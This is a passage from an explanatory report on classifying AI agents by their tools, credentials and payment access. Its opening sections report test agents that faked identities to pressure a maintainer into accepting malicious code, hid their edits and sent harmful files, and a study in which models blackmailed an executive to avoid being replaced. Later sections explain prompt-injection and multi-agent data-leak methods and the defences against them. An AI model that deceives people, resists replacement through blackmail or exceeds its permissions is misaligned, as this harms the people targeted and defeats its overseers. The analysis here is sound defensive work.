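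In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, where anyone can propose a change but a maintainer must approve it. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

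Agents also sent people messages and files to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. A member of the public who was suspicious of one file opened it in an isolated environment. Another agent left public messages that offered to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts.

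AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being vigilant. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The activity had gone undetected since 25 July because nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the agents.

Human approval is the usual safeguard for a risky action, and it worked here. But the agent could write to the person whose approval it needed, so it tried to deceive them. An agent that can only edit files has no comparable way to influence its reviewer.

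The explanation for the agents' behaviour is incomplete. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but in others the agent had all the instructions it needed and still went beyond them. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that the people were real. Its own report is the main evidence so far, since AISI declined Scientific American's interview requests and is still working out the scope of an independent review with METR.

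A travel assistant with its safeguards on and no hacking task is much less likely to behave like this. But these agents wrote to strangers without breaking out of their sandbox, using a connection that AISI had opened for downloads.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic had tested a more artificial case of an agent putting pressure on a person. For *Agentic Misalignment*, its researchers gave 16 models the role of "Alex", an assistant that read all of a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main blackmail test, the model had instructions to serve American interests. It then learned from the emails that the company was changing direction and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, would replace it that afternoon with a model that had different goals. Other emails showed that Johnson was having an affair.

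Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1, 15% for GPT-4o and zero for Llama 4 Maverick, although a small addition to the prompt raised Llama's rate to 12%.

The researchers had deliberately removed the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that the chief executive was out of reach. When the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals, the researchers saw no such behaviour. The percentages therefore show what models might do when harm looks like the only way to reach a goal, but they are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would threaten anyone. Anthropic knew of no real case at the time.

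The test also depended on Alex's level of messaging access. If Alex had only been able to draft messages, a reviewer could have seen the threat before Johnson did.

Later Claude models did much better on this test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. Training on similar dilemmas brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models.

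A training experiment on the older Claude Sonnet 4 suggests why. Training on examples of an assistant declining to do harm lowered the model's average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests from 22% to only 15%, while examples in which the assistant also explained its reasons lowered it to about 3%. A model can apparently learn to pass a particular test without learning much about why the behaviour is wrong.

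*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as agents. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 did not threaten anyone over an affair, but it invented people to get its code approved. A low blackmail rate is therefore a weak reason to let a system write to anyone.

### How an agent pays for a hotel

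A payment passes through several companies, and each can refuse it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets out what each should check when an AI agent makes the purchase. In April 2026, Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop it further.

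The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one of several competing protocols, and PYMNTS doubts in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) that any one of them will win. The current version of AP2 has a pre-release number and, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away.

Suppose the user wants the Paris system to book a hotel overnight for at most 300 euros. Under the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would work as follows.

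1. The system drafts two documents called open mandates. One describes what it may buy, and the other limits how much it may pay and to whom.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that involves no language model, shows the mandates to the user, who approves and signs them. The mandates contain the system's public key, which ties them to that system, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The hotel prepares a booking with a final price and signs it.
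4. The system signs two closed mandates for this booking. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the booking, so a later change to the price would no longer match.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment with the user's limits. A card network may do the same. If the payment passes, the provider releases the credential needed to pay.
6. The hotel compares the booking with the user's conditions. Its payment processor then checks that the credential is meant for this booking and takes the money.
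7. The hotel and the processor return signed receipts, which record whether each accepted or rejected the purchase.

If the user is present, they see the finished booking and sign the closed mandates themselves, so the system never has to decide alone.

AP2 requires ordinary code with fixed rules to carry out every check, even at a company that uses a language model to communicate. A hidden instruction that manipulates the Paris system can't make the wallet accept 400 euros. It could still make the system draft a mandate with a much higher limit, and the only safeguard would be the user noticing it in step 2. It could also steer the system to a poor hotel that costs 299 euros.

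The checks are not fully independent, because one company may supply the agent, the trusted surface and the wallet. AP2 even allows one company to play all five roles in a purchase. A flaw at that company could defeat several checks at once, much as the shared package service did in OpenAI's sandboxes.

### Who bears a loss

The signatures help establish who made a mistake, but the protocol doesn't decide who pays for it. Each payment network sets its own liability rules. An earlier version of AP2 includes a non-binding guide to the evidence in common disputes, and that guide fits the hotel booking well.

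| What went wrong | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The system chose the wrong dates and the user approved the final booking | The user's signature on those dates |
| The system booked alone and exceeded the user's limit | The difference between the user's mandate and the booking |
| The hotel took the money and provided no room | The payment record, and no record that the hotel provided the room |
| A thief took over the user's account | Login and signing records |

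In most cases, the guide recommends holding the user, the merchant or the card issuer responsible. It makes an exception when the agent gets a crucial decision wrong. An agent has no money, so in practice a network would probably have to pursue the company that supplies the agent.

The hardest case is when every check succeeds. If the user's mandate never mentioned location and the system books a 290-euro hotel an hour from the Louvre, the signatures prove that everyone followed the instructions, and the user would most likely have to pay.

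Merchants can reduce such errors by checking with the user. In AP2's example, a user asks for two concert tickets near the stage for at most $1,000, and three kinds of seat fit the request. The merchant may ask the user to choose or may sell the cheapest. Some merchants will prefer not to ask, because asking can lose them the sale.

### A spending cap in numbers

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can sign, including a maximum per purchase, a total budget for repeated purchases, a limit on how often the agent may buy, and a list of approved merchants. It has no separate daily spending cap, but a wallet or bank could add one, or the user could sign a new budget each day that expires at midnight.

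Suppose the user's card has 5,000 euros available and the system spends wrongly for three days before anyone notices. The user has considered a cap of 300 euros per purchase, a cap of 500 euros per day, and a list of three merchants: a railway, a hotel and a museum. The table applies if every check works and nobody gives a refund.

| Limits in force | Largest loss in three days | Who can receive the money |
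|---|---|---|
| None | €5,000 | Anyone |
| €300 per purchase | €5,000, in 17 purchases | Anyone |
| €500 per day | €1,500 | Anyone |
| Approved merchants | €5,000 | The three merchants |
| All three | €1,500 | The three merchants |
| All three, plus a total budget of €900 | €900 | The three merchants |

In general, the loss can't exceed the smallest of four amounts:

L ≤ min(B, p × n, d × t, T)

Here B is the money available, p the cap per purchase, n the number of purchases, d the daily cap, t the number of days before someone stops the system, and T the total budget. A cap per purchase does little to limit the loss by itself, because the system can keep buying until the card is empty. If the user also limits the system to one purchase a day, n is 3 and the largest loss falls to 900 euros.

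The merchant list keeps the money away from strangers and leaves the user with three known businesses to ask for a refund, but it doesn't lower the maximum. It would protect the user much less if it included an online marketplace with thousands of sellers.

The caps also have to cover all merchants together. If the wallet allowed 500 euros a day at each of the three merchants, the system could spend 4,500 euros in three days. Whoever enforces a total budget must therefore keep a running total of all purchases, whereas anyone can check a per-purchase cap by looking at one payment. None of these limits applies if the system can reach the card another way, for example through a browser in which a shop has saved it.

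### Why messages are harder to limit

Spending can be capped because payments can be summed. Two payments of 200 euros total 400 euros regardless of who receives them, and the wallet can check that total against the budget before releasing the second payment.

An operator can limit a system to ten emails a day, but that doesn't limit the harm those emails can do. Nine might ask about breakfast and the tenth might send both passport numbers to a stranger. A limit on length wouldn't help, since a passport number can be shorter than a greeting. It is worth having software search outgoing messages for known secrets, but software can't predict what a clerk or colleague will do after reading a persuasive lie.

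A spending cap sets an exact limit on the financial loss from a purchase, but not on its other consequences. A ticket for the wrong day might cost 80 euros and also make the user miss a job interview. Email accounts have no setting that limits even the financial loss a message can cause.

### Cards and cryptocurrency

With a card, the user can dispute a payment after it has gone through, and the card network can return the money. AP2 is designed to keep its dispute process close to this one. A cryptocurrency transfer usually has no third party to settle disputes, so once it is final, the user generally gets the money back only if the recipient chooses to return it.

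The maximum loss can be the same for card and cryptocurrency payments, since a wallet that holds 50 euros of cryptocurrency can't lose more than 50 euros. But the user can expect to recover more of a loss when the payment was by card. If the Paris system wrongly spends 900 euros by card at the three merchants, the user may get some or all of it back, but 900 euros of cryptocurrency sent to a stranger is probably gone.

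Stolen credentials are also more dangerous with cryptocurrency. A bank can cancel a stolen card number, but a thief who copies the private key to an ordinary crypto wallet can empty it from another computer, bypassing the spending limits in the agent's software. AP2 does not require a particular payment method, so a signed mandate can limit a crypto payment without giving the user any right to reverse it.

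Stein examined payment tools because financial regulators worry that agents will make riskier transactions, such as those in cryptocurrency, on a larger scale, with less oversight and fewer ways to reverse them. The number of public MCP servers with tools that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. He also found a trend towards tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency.

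The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold, while the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it provides no evidence that payments are becoming a larger share of what developers publish. By February 2026, payment servers made up about 8% of the servers in the dataset.

The count has other weaknesses. A language model decided which servers could make payments, and six human reviewers agreed with its classifications 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. A server counts even if only one of its tools can make payments, and nobody knows how many payments these tools have made. Stein presents the figures as an early signal for regulators, who would need interviews and usage data to learn whether agents are moving much money. The work was part of a collaboration between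 AISI and the Bank of England.

### Whether payment belongs at the top

The best reason to rank payment above messaging is that money buys other abilities. With 900 euros, a system could rent computing power to run more programs, or hire a freelancer to collect a parcel, open an account or phone a hotel, even if its operator has withheld the phone tool. Money is also more dependable than persuasion. The open-source maintainer refused the agent's requests, but a company that rents out servers wants to make the sale.

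Messages cost almost nothing, and nothing inherent limits how many a system can send. AISI's agents created identities, approached strangers and recruited other agents without any reported spending. Messages can also obtain money. If an operator caps a system's wallet at 300 euros, the system could still persuade the finance department to pay a false invoice for far more.

The order therefore depends on how much messaging and payment access the operator grants. Unrestricted payments to anyone, with no total budget, belong at the top, because the agent can use them to buy as much labour and computing power as the account allows. Permission to message anyone comes next. Small payments to approved merchants rank below that, since the operator knows the largest possible loss and a merchant such as a railway doesn't sell computing power. Drafts that a user must send rank lower still, close to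 a chatbot's ordinary replies.

Messages to approved contacts are the hardest to assign to a tier, because the power they give the system depends on who is on the list. A list with only the hotel's reception desk gives the system less power than a 300-euro card, but one that includes the company's finance director may give it considerably more. For the Paris trip, the user could reasonably let the system pay the hotel up to 300 euros but still insist on reading every email to the finance department.

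## Whether general-purpose tools make the tiers collapse

A serious objection to sorting systems by their tools is that one browser can change accounts, send messages and make payments. How far this objection applies depends on what the tool can reach from where it runs.

### The collapse argument

Let P be the set of tools an operator grants. Let C(P) be every effect the system can bring about by using those tools in sequence, in any order and as often as it likes, with each result available to the next step. Let R be the effects that the operator reserves for higher tiers, such as messages to strangers if the system is only supposed to run code. The tier holds only if

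C(P) ∩ R = ∅

which means that C(P) and R have no effect in common.

Adding a tool never makes C(P) smaller, and it can add effects that neither the old tools nor the new one could cause alone. For example, a tool that only reads the user's inbox can't send its contents anywhere, and a tool that only fetches web pages can't see the inbox, but a system with both can leak an email by putting its text into a web address it requests. An operator therefore can't determine a system's tier by taking the highest tier assigned to any of its tools.

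General-purpose tools, which account for about half of the downloads Stein counted, seem to make matters much worse:

1. A code interpreter can run any program, and a browser can visit any site.
2. On a connected computer, some program or site can send messages, and some program or site can make payments.
3. C(P) therefore contains messages and payments even if the interpreter is the only tool in P.
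4. A system with a single code tool belongs in the top tier, so the tiers below it are useless for classifying such systems.

Steps 3 and 4 follow if step 2 is true. But step 2 describes the computer and its accounts, not the tool, and it is false for some of the set-ups in earlier sections.

| Grant | Can it message outsiders? | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed code | No | No |
| Code with open network access and no credentials | Yes, through web forms, forums and new accounts | Only with a credential it finds or a person it persuades |
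| Browser logged in to email and to a shop with a saved card | Yes | Yes |
| Payment tool limited to three merchants | Only in a booking note or payment reference | Yes, up to the spending cap |

An agent that can run code with network access can send messages, because it needs only a route to a server that accepts them. This access doesn't by itself let the agent make payments, which also require money. Its code can create a cryptocurrency wallet in seconds, but the wallet starts out empty.

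The logged-in browser is the clearest case of the tiers collapsing. A payment tool, by contrast, belongs to the top tier but can't read the user's files or run a program. So an operator who grants one of the five tiers doesn't automatically grant the tiers below it.

### Permission and authority

P lists a system's permissions, and C(P) describes its authority. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates the difference with a password file that Alice can read and Bob can't. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, though his permissions haven't changed. Karp (2026) gave another example on a mailing list for computer security researchers. A user may have permission only to call a service, but if the service updates a database in response, the user has authority to make that update.

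Miller and Shapiro also show how design can narrow the gap, using two Unix commands that can copy a file. The user gives cp two file names. Because cp has to open whatever files the user names, it needs access to every file the user can read or write. When the user copies a file with cat, the command line opens the two files and passes them to the program already open, so cat needs access to only those two. Ordinary systems still run cat with all of the user's authority.

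Someone setting up the Paris system faces the same choice. If the system receives the name of a hotel and looks up the login in the user's password manager, it needs access to the whole password manager. If it receives a connection already open to one booking, it can affect only that booking.

In *Authority Analysis for Least Privilege Environments*, Murray and Lowe point out that conventional checks find the permissions a program can acquire but miss the indirect effects it can cause. A tier based on a list of tools has the same weakness. A later paper, *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016), formally defines permission and authority and separates what a program can do now from what it might eventually do.

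### The confused deputy

A program can also end up using its authority for the wrong person. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run, let users name a file for optional debugging output. According to lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler recorded computing time in a billing file that it could write to and ordinary users could not. A user named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the bills.

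The user authorized the compiler to write in the user's own directory, and the company authorized it to write to the billing file. The access check didn't identify which authorization the compiler was using.

An AI agent that follows a hidden instruction is in much the same position. It has the user's authority over an email account, but the instruction came from a stranger's web page. The email service checks only that the login is valid.

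One classic remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and grants access to it. A user who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler a capability for the chosen file, and no user would have one for the billing file. This works less well for agents, because an attacker can hide an instruction to do something the user is entitled to do, such as sending the user's own passport number. Every capability involved would be valid, so a defence must also track who supplied the instruction and where the data came from.

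### Limits on checking permissions in advance

If software could compute C(P) for any set-up, operators could check case by case whether the tiers collapse. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no general procedure can solve even a narrower version of this problem.

They represented a computer system as a table with a row for each subject, such as a program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to that object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give another program the right to read it. Commands can test whether certain rights are present, add or delete rights, and create or destroy subjects and objects. A right leaks if some command enters it in a cell that didn't already contain it. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence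 of commands can leak it.

Harrison and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether a given starting table is safe. The proof constructs commands that imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Each subject stands for one cell of the machine's memory tape, and its rights record what the cell contains. The commands create a new subject when the machine needs more tape. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will reach that state, so none can predict every leak. They also show that there is a single fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can decide the safety of every starting table.

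The result leaves room for restricted systems. If each command performs only one basic operation, the question can be decided. By their count, the shortest route to a leak then takes at most

g(|S₀| + 1)(|O₀| + 1) + 1

steps, where g is the number of kinds of right, |S₀| is the number of subjects at the start and |O₀| is the number of objects, including the subjects. With three kinds of right, two subjects and four objects, the limit is 3 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 46 steps, so a program can check every possibility. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the analysis of how hard this restricted case is, which had wrongly assumed that deletions don't matter.

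Harrison and colleagues thought such one-operation systems were too limited to be realistic. They also showed that if commands can't create anything, the question can always be answered, but answering it may take impractically long.

### Take-grant systems

Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a more useful restricted system in the same year, 1976. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, a program can decide safety for this system in linear time, so doubling the size of the system roughly doubles the work. Bishop describes the system's rules in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*.

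In the model, subjects and objects are points, and rights are labelled arrows between them. The rights include "read", "write", "take" and "grant". If A has the take right over B, A can acquire any right that B holds. If A has the grant right over B, A can give B any right that A holds. Subjects can also create new points and remove their own rights. A right can spread only along certain chains of take and grant arrows, so a program can look for those chains instead of trying every sequence of actions.

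The PocketOS deletion fits this model well. Permission to read a file that contains a token works like a take right, because whoever reads the token can use it. The graph has one arrow labelled "take" from the agent to the file and another labelled "delete" from the file to the database. Applying the take rule once gives the agent the right to delete the database.

A checker would have found this path immediately if the graph had shown everything the token could do. But a graph based on the token's intended use, managing web domains, would have left out the arrow to the database.

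Bishop adds rules for information, which can move even when no right is transferred. If a subject can read one thing and write to another, information can pass from the first to the second. An agent that can read the user's inbox and fill in a hotel's contact form therefore creates a path from the inbox to the hotel. Bishop treats every possible transfer as if it had happened. This overstates the danger in most cases but suits an agent that might follow a hidden instruction.

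### What the theory means for AI agents

For tool tiers, the general theorem is a reason not to buy one program to certify every company's accounts, tokens and sharing rules, but it doesn't prove that the tiers collapse. Harrison and colleagues stressed that people can still prove individual systems safe, and Miller and Shapiro complain that readers often take the result to mean that nobody can ever decide whether a system is safe.

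It is obvious without any algorithm what many agents can do. For example, a sealed container with no keys can't email a stranger, while a program with open internet access can. The hard cases fall between these extremes, especially where an account can create other accounts, issue new tokens or share its own rights. A company can make these cases easier by choosing simpler rules for who may pass on access.

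The models also leave out human behavior and implementation flaws. A table of rights can't be used to predict whether a hotel clerk will believe a persuasive email. Bishop distinguishes a safe model from a secure system, which must implement the model correctly. The package service in OpenAI's test environment was meant to give agents no route to the open internet, but a flaw in the software gave them one. Analyzing the intended permissions could not have revealed the flaw.

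Reliable software can make the bound on an agent's authority much tighter. Harrison and colleagues recommend removing trusted subjects from the table before testing for leaks, because otherwise a file's owner always counts as a possible source of a leak. Miller and Shapiro similarly criticise analyses that treat every program as hostile and so ignore programs that limit access. In the Paris system, the wallet that enforces a spending cap is one of these programs. An operator can rely on its fixed code to refuse an excessive payment while assuming the model might request anything.

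### One code tool for hundreds of functions

A recent design trend makes tool lists even less informative. In an ordinary tool call, the model requests one function at a time and the scaffold receives its name. Anthropic's code execution with MCP and Cloudflare's Code Mode instead present tools as a code library, and the model writes a program that calls the functions it needs. The model then doesn't have to read every tool description in advance or pass each intermediate result through its context.

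The tool list may then have a single entry, "run code", that lets the system call hundreds of functions. For the Paris trip, one program could check forty hotels, email the five cheapest and pay the first that replies. If the scaffold asks for approval only when the program starts, the user gets one approval request, for code they may not be able to read. Someone who classified the system by its tool list would put it in the second tier, even though it can send messages and spend money.

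The functions still have names inside the program, however. Software outside the sandbox can intercept each call to the email function and compare the recipient with an approved list, just as it would for an ordinary tool call. If the library functions are the only way out of the sandbox, the program can do more things faster, but it has only the kinds of access that the operator put in the library. C(P) is then about the same as if the operator had granted each function separately, so the tiers remain distinct even though the tool list has collapsed.

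A code library and a computer-control tool may both count as general-purpose, but an operator can put precise limits on the library much more easily. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) contrast a function for sending email, which has a fixed meaning, with a mouse click at a pair of coordinates. The same click might log in to an account, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen, so software can't determine its effect from the coordinates alone.

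### What collapse requires

The best reply to the collapse argument is that a general-purpose tool can't reach a higher tier without outbound network access, a usable credential, a person who cooperates or a flaw in its isolation. The operator can limit network access and credentials directly, whatever the tool is called.

Miller and Shapiro's model gives a reason to expect such limits to work. In it, "only connectivity begets connectivity", meaning that all new access has to come from existing access. If no chain of connections leads from the agent to the wallet, the agent can't create one, whatever code it writes.

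Their model makes an exception for data. A program that can find or work out a number has that number, even if it is someone's private key. Most passwords and tokens are data, so an agent that reads one in a stray file gains a new connection. The principle therefore protects an account only if the agent can't read the account's credentials.

Noyan goes further and argues that an agent shouldn't hold a credential unless the current task needs it. Noyan proposes that the agent's role limit which permissions it can receive, a classifier predict which permissions the task needs, and a fixed rule remove dangerous combinations. An engineering agent that has to summarise one internal page would get permission to read such pages and nothing else, although its role allows twelve other permissions. The classifier uses the task description, not the agent's own account of what it needs, which might be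 exaggerated.

Nobody has yet tested how well the whole design works, and a hidden instruction in the task description could still mislead the classifier. Noyan's dataset of 600 invented office tasks shows that tight limits get in the way of ordinary work. The first attempt had 46 cases in which a task needed a permission that the department's role didn't allow. Noyan reduced these to three by revising the tasks and the company's policy together. A real company would find many of these gaps only when an employee's agent refused to do something useful.

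Cooperating people are the hardest to control because an operator can restrict whom the agent may write to, but can't easily restrict what those people will do. If the finance department pays any invoice that arrives from a colleague's address, an agent with email access also has access to the company's money. The company can prevent this without changing the agent's tools by requiring the finance department to confirm new invoices by phone.

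### Rules on combinations

Some rules restrict combinations of tools, because two tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Simon Willison, a programmer and writer, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. If any one of the three is removed, an attacker can't use prompt injection to steal the data.

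Meta's Rule of Two similarly allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session unless a person supervises it or some other reliable check is in place. The properties are processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an attacker who wants to delete a database instead of stealing it.

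Both rules work best when the operator counts properties rather than tools. Open network access can supply two properties, because a program can download a stranger's page and send data to a stranger's server. A spreadsheet of passport numbers supplies the third. A browser logged in to email has all three by itself, but a rule about combinations of named tools would allow it because it is only one tool.

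The same gap could appear in Noyan's ban on combining database access with web requests or external email. If an agent can read the database and run code with network access, it can make the web request through a program, so the ban has to cover every way of sending data out of the system.

These rules also limit what a system can do in one unsupervised session. The Paris system reads hotel reviews by strangers, holds passport numbers and makes bookings, so it has all three of Meta's properties. The user could supervise each booking or split the task between two sessions, one that reads reviews and chooses a hotel and another that books it without seeing the reviews. The split works if the first session passes on only a number from a fixed list of hotels, because a paragraph of text may carry a hidden instruction to the second session.

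The combination rules don't protect against an agent's own mistakes. At PocketOS, an agent with access to sensitive systems and the ability to change them deleted the database with no attacker involved. Meta's rule would allow an agent to have both as long as it read nothing untrusted.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent read untrusted material while limiting what that material can influence. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. Suppose the user asks the Paris system to find the hotel's address in a confirmation email and write to ask about late check-in.

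1. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that searches the inbox, extracts an address and sends the question.
2. An interpreter, a program that runs the code line by line, fetches the confirmation email.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with a list of who may read it.
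5. Before the message goes out, ordinary code checks the tags against the operator's policy and allows or refuses the call.

A hidden instruction in the email can't make the system forward the whole inbox, because the program contains no such step. But it could make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. The tags are meant to guard against this by letting a policy refuse to send private data to an address that came from an untrusted email. The system has the same tools as before, but a hidden instruction can cause only effects that the program already allows.

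A fixed program is also much easier to analyse than everything an agent might do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that checks the whole program before any tool runs. One rule is that when the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may depend on untrusted data. If some path through the program breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the model tries to repair the program. This is practical partly because CaMeL accepts only a restricted form of Python without open-ended loops. The checker also simplifies the remaining loops, so it can reject some safe programs.

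### CaMeL's results and costs

Researchers have mostly tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals set in an office, a bank, the messaging service Slack and a travel agency. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in the original evaluation, with comparable task performance.

Later tests found a larger loss of usefulness. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo to systems in which a main agent delegates work to several specialised ones. They ran 949 attacks against each of five models, first without CaMeL, then with CaMeL on each agent separately, and finally with multi-CaMeL, which also controls what agents pass to each other. They measured the loss of usefulness on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a separate set of professional tasks.

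| Measure | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Change in tasks completed, average | – | −21.6 points | −24.8 points |
| Change in tasks completed, two strongest models | – | −13.4 points | About −14 points |

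The average of 12.9% comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so CaMeL could not improve its security on this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this result may be due more to the benchmark's attacks than to the model, since attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every frontier model in large public contests. An operator with a strong model gives up about one task in seven in return for CaMeL's guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

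AgentDojo's usefulness scores for attacked systems can include failures that no defence could prevent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that in some tasks the planted instruction overwrites information the agent needs, such as the details of a bill it has to pay. This flaw doesn't affect the losses in the table, which come from tasks without attacks.

About nine of 4,745 attempted attacks succeeded against CaMeL on separate agents, and all of them crossed a boundary between agents. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a main agent asked one agent for information about job applicants from a database and asked another to send a summary to a colleague. The summary contained an instruction planted in the database. Each agent followed its own rules, which led the second agent to treat everything from the main agent as a trusted request and also email the applicants' details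 to an outside address.

This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with text gaining authority from whoever passes it on. It is also an example of C(P) growing when safe parts are combined. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such system with two or more agents and at least one untrusted source has this weakness. Multi-CaMeL removes it by sending instructions and data separately, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. This protection lowered the average score by only about three more points.

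CaMeL fits computer control less well. Foerster and colleagues had a model write a complete plan before seeing the screen, with branches for what the system might find there. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could also get the system to take a branch already in the plan, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues left out data-flow policies, which are hard to apply here because a click has no fixed meaning.

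CaMeL is designed to stop hidden instructions, and it treats the user's request as trusted. If the model that writes the program breaks the rules on its own, the operator's policies can still block harmful calls, but only those they forbid. The agents in AISI's July tests deceived strangers without any hidden instruction from an attacker, so separating trusted from untrusted text would not have addressed the main problem. Limits on network access and recipients would still have applied.

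### Permission manifests

A phone app has to declare whether it needs the camera or the user's location, and the phone blocks access to anything the app hasn't declared. MCP servers usually have no such limit. Many run on the user's own computer with all the user's privileges, so a server that looks up addresses may also be able to read private files.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies the phone model to MCP. Each server gets a manifest listing the files, network addresses and other resources it needs, and separate software runs the server within those limits. In one example, a maps server secretly contacts an attacker's machine instead of Google's. If the manifest allows only Google's address, the connection fails, even if the model and the user notice nothing wrong.

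Bühler and colleagues built a dataset of the 296 most popular MCP servers and developed a way to generate manifests automatically from a server's code. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers. Of the manifests that received a reply, 80.9% needed no changes, and the available permissions covered everything the servers required. The software blocked most of the threats in a set of malicious servers and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds, far less than the time a model takes to write a request.

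The remaining 19.1% still matters because a manifest can break the server by allowing too little or leave the risk in place by allowing too much. Someone therefore has to review the generated manifests, at least for servers that handle valuable data.

A manifest is also much more reliable than the read-only hint that a server's publisher supplies, because the operating environment enforces it. But it can't detect misuse of access that the server legitimately needs. An email server must be able to send email, so its manifest would allow a message that contains the user's passport number. An accurate manifest for a browser might have to list the entire internet. Manifests can therefore keep a narrow tool within its intended scope, but they do little to restrain general-purpose tools.

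### Which boundaries survive

Whether two tiers merge depends on specific connections, most of which an operator can inspect.

| Boundary | What removes it | What keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed code and control of accounts | A working credential that the program can read or use | A sealed sandbox with keys stored elsewhere |
| Sandboxed code and external messages | Open network access | No network, or approved sites where visitors can't post |
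| Control of files and external messages | A browser that can reach email or public web forms | Write access to one folder, with the agent's commands offline |
| External messages and payments | A saved card, a wallet key or a recipient who pays on request | An enforced budget, and payers who confirm requests separately |

The boundary around sealed code is the firmest because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about what the code is for. It holds for any program the model might write, as long as the sandbox has no flaws and no other tool in the system carries the results outside it.

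Payments stay a separate tier more often than messages do, because open network access doesn't give an agent money to spend. A bank or wallet can also enforce a limit, as long as the agent has no other way to use the card.

The tiers for computer control and external messaging merge most easily. Nearly every useful browser can reach a site that accepts messages, and blocking all such sites would block most of the web. An operator who grants ordinary browser access should treat the system as able to write to strangers, even if the tool list doesn't mention email.

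On a typical laptop, the browser stays logged in to email, cloud storage and a shop, so an agent that controls the computer can also send messages and make payments, and the three tiers are effectively one. An operator who wants to separate them has to give the agent its own machine and accounts, and connect only the accounts that the task requires.

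## Whether tool access can define an autonomous agent

An operator who knows a system's tools, credentials and network access can work out much of what the system is able to affect. Some researchers also use tools to define agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude, defines an agent as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". It is less clear whether such a definition can identify autonomous agents, because a system can have powerful tools and still do nothing without its user's consent.

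### The case for the definition

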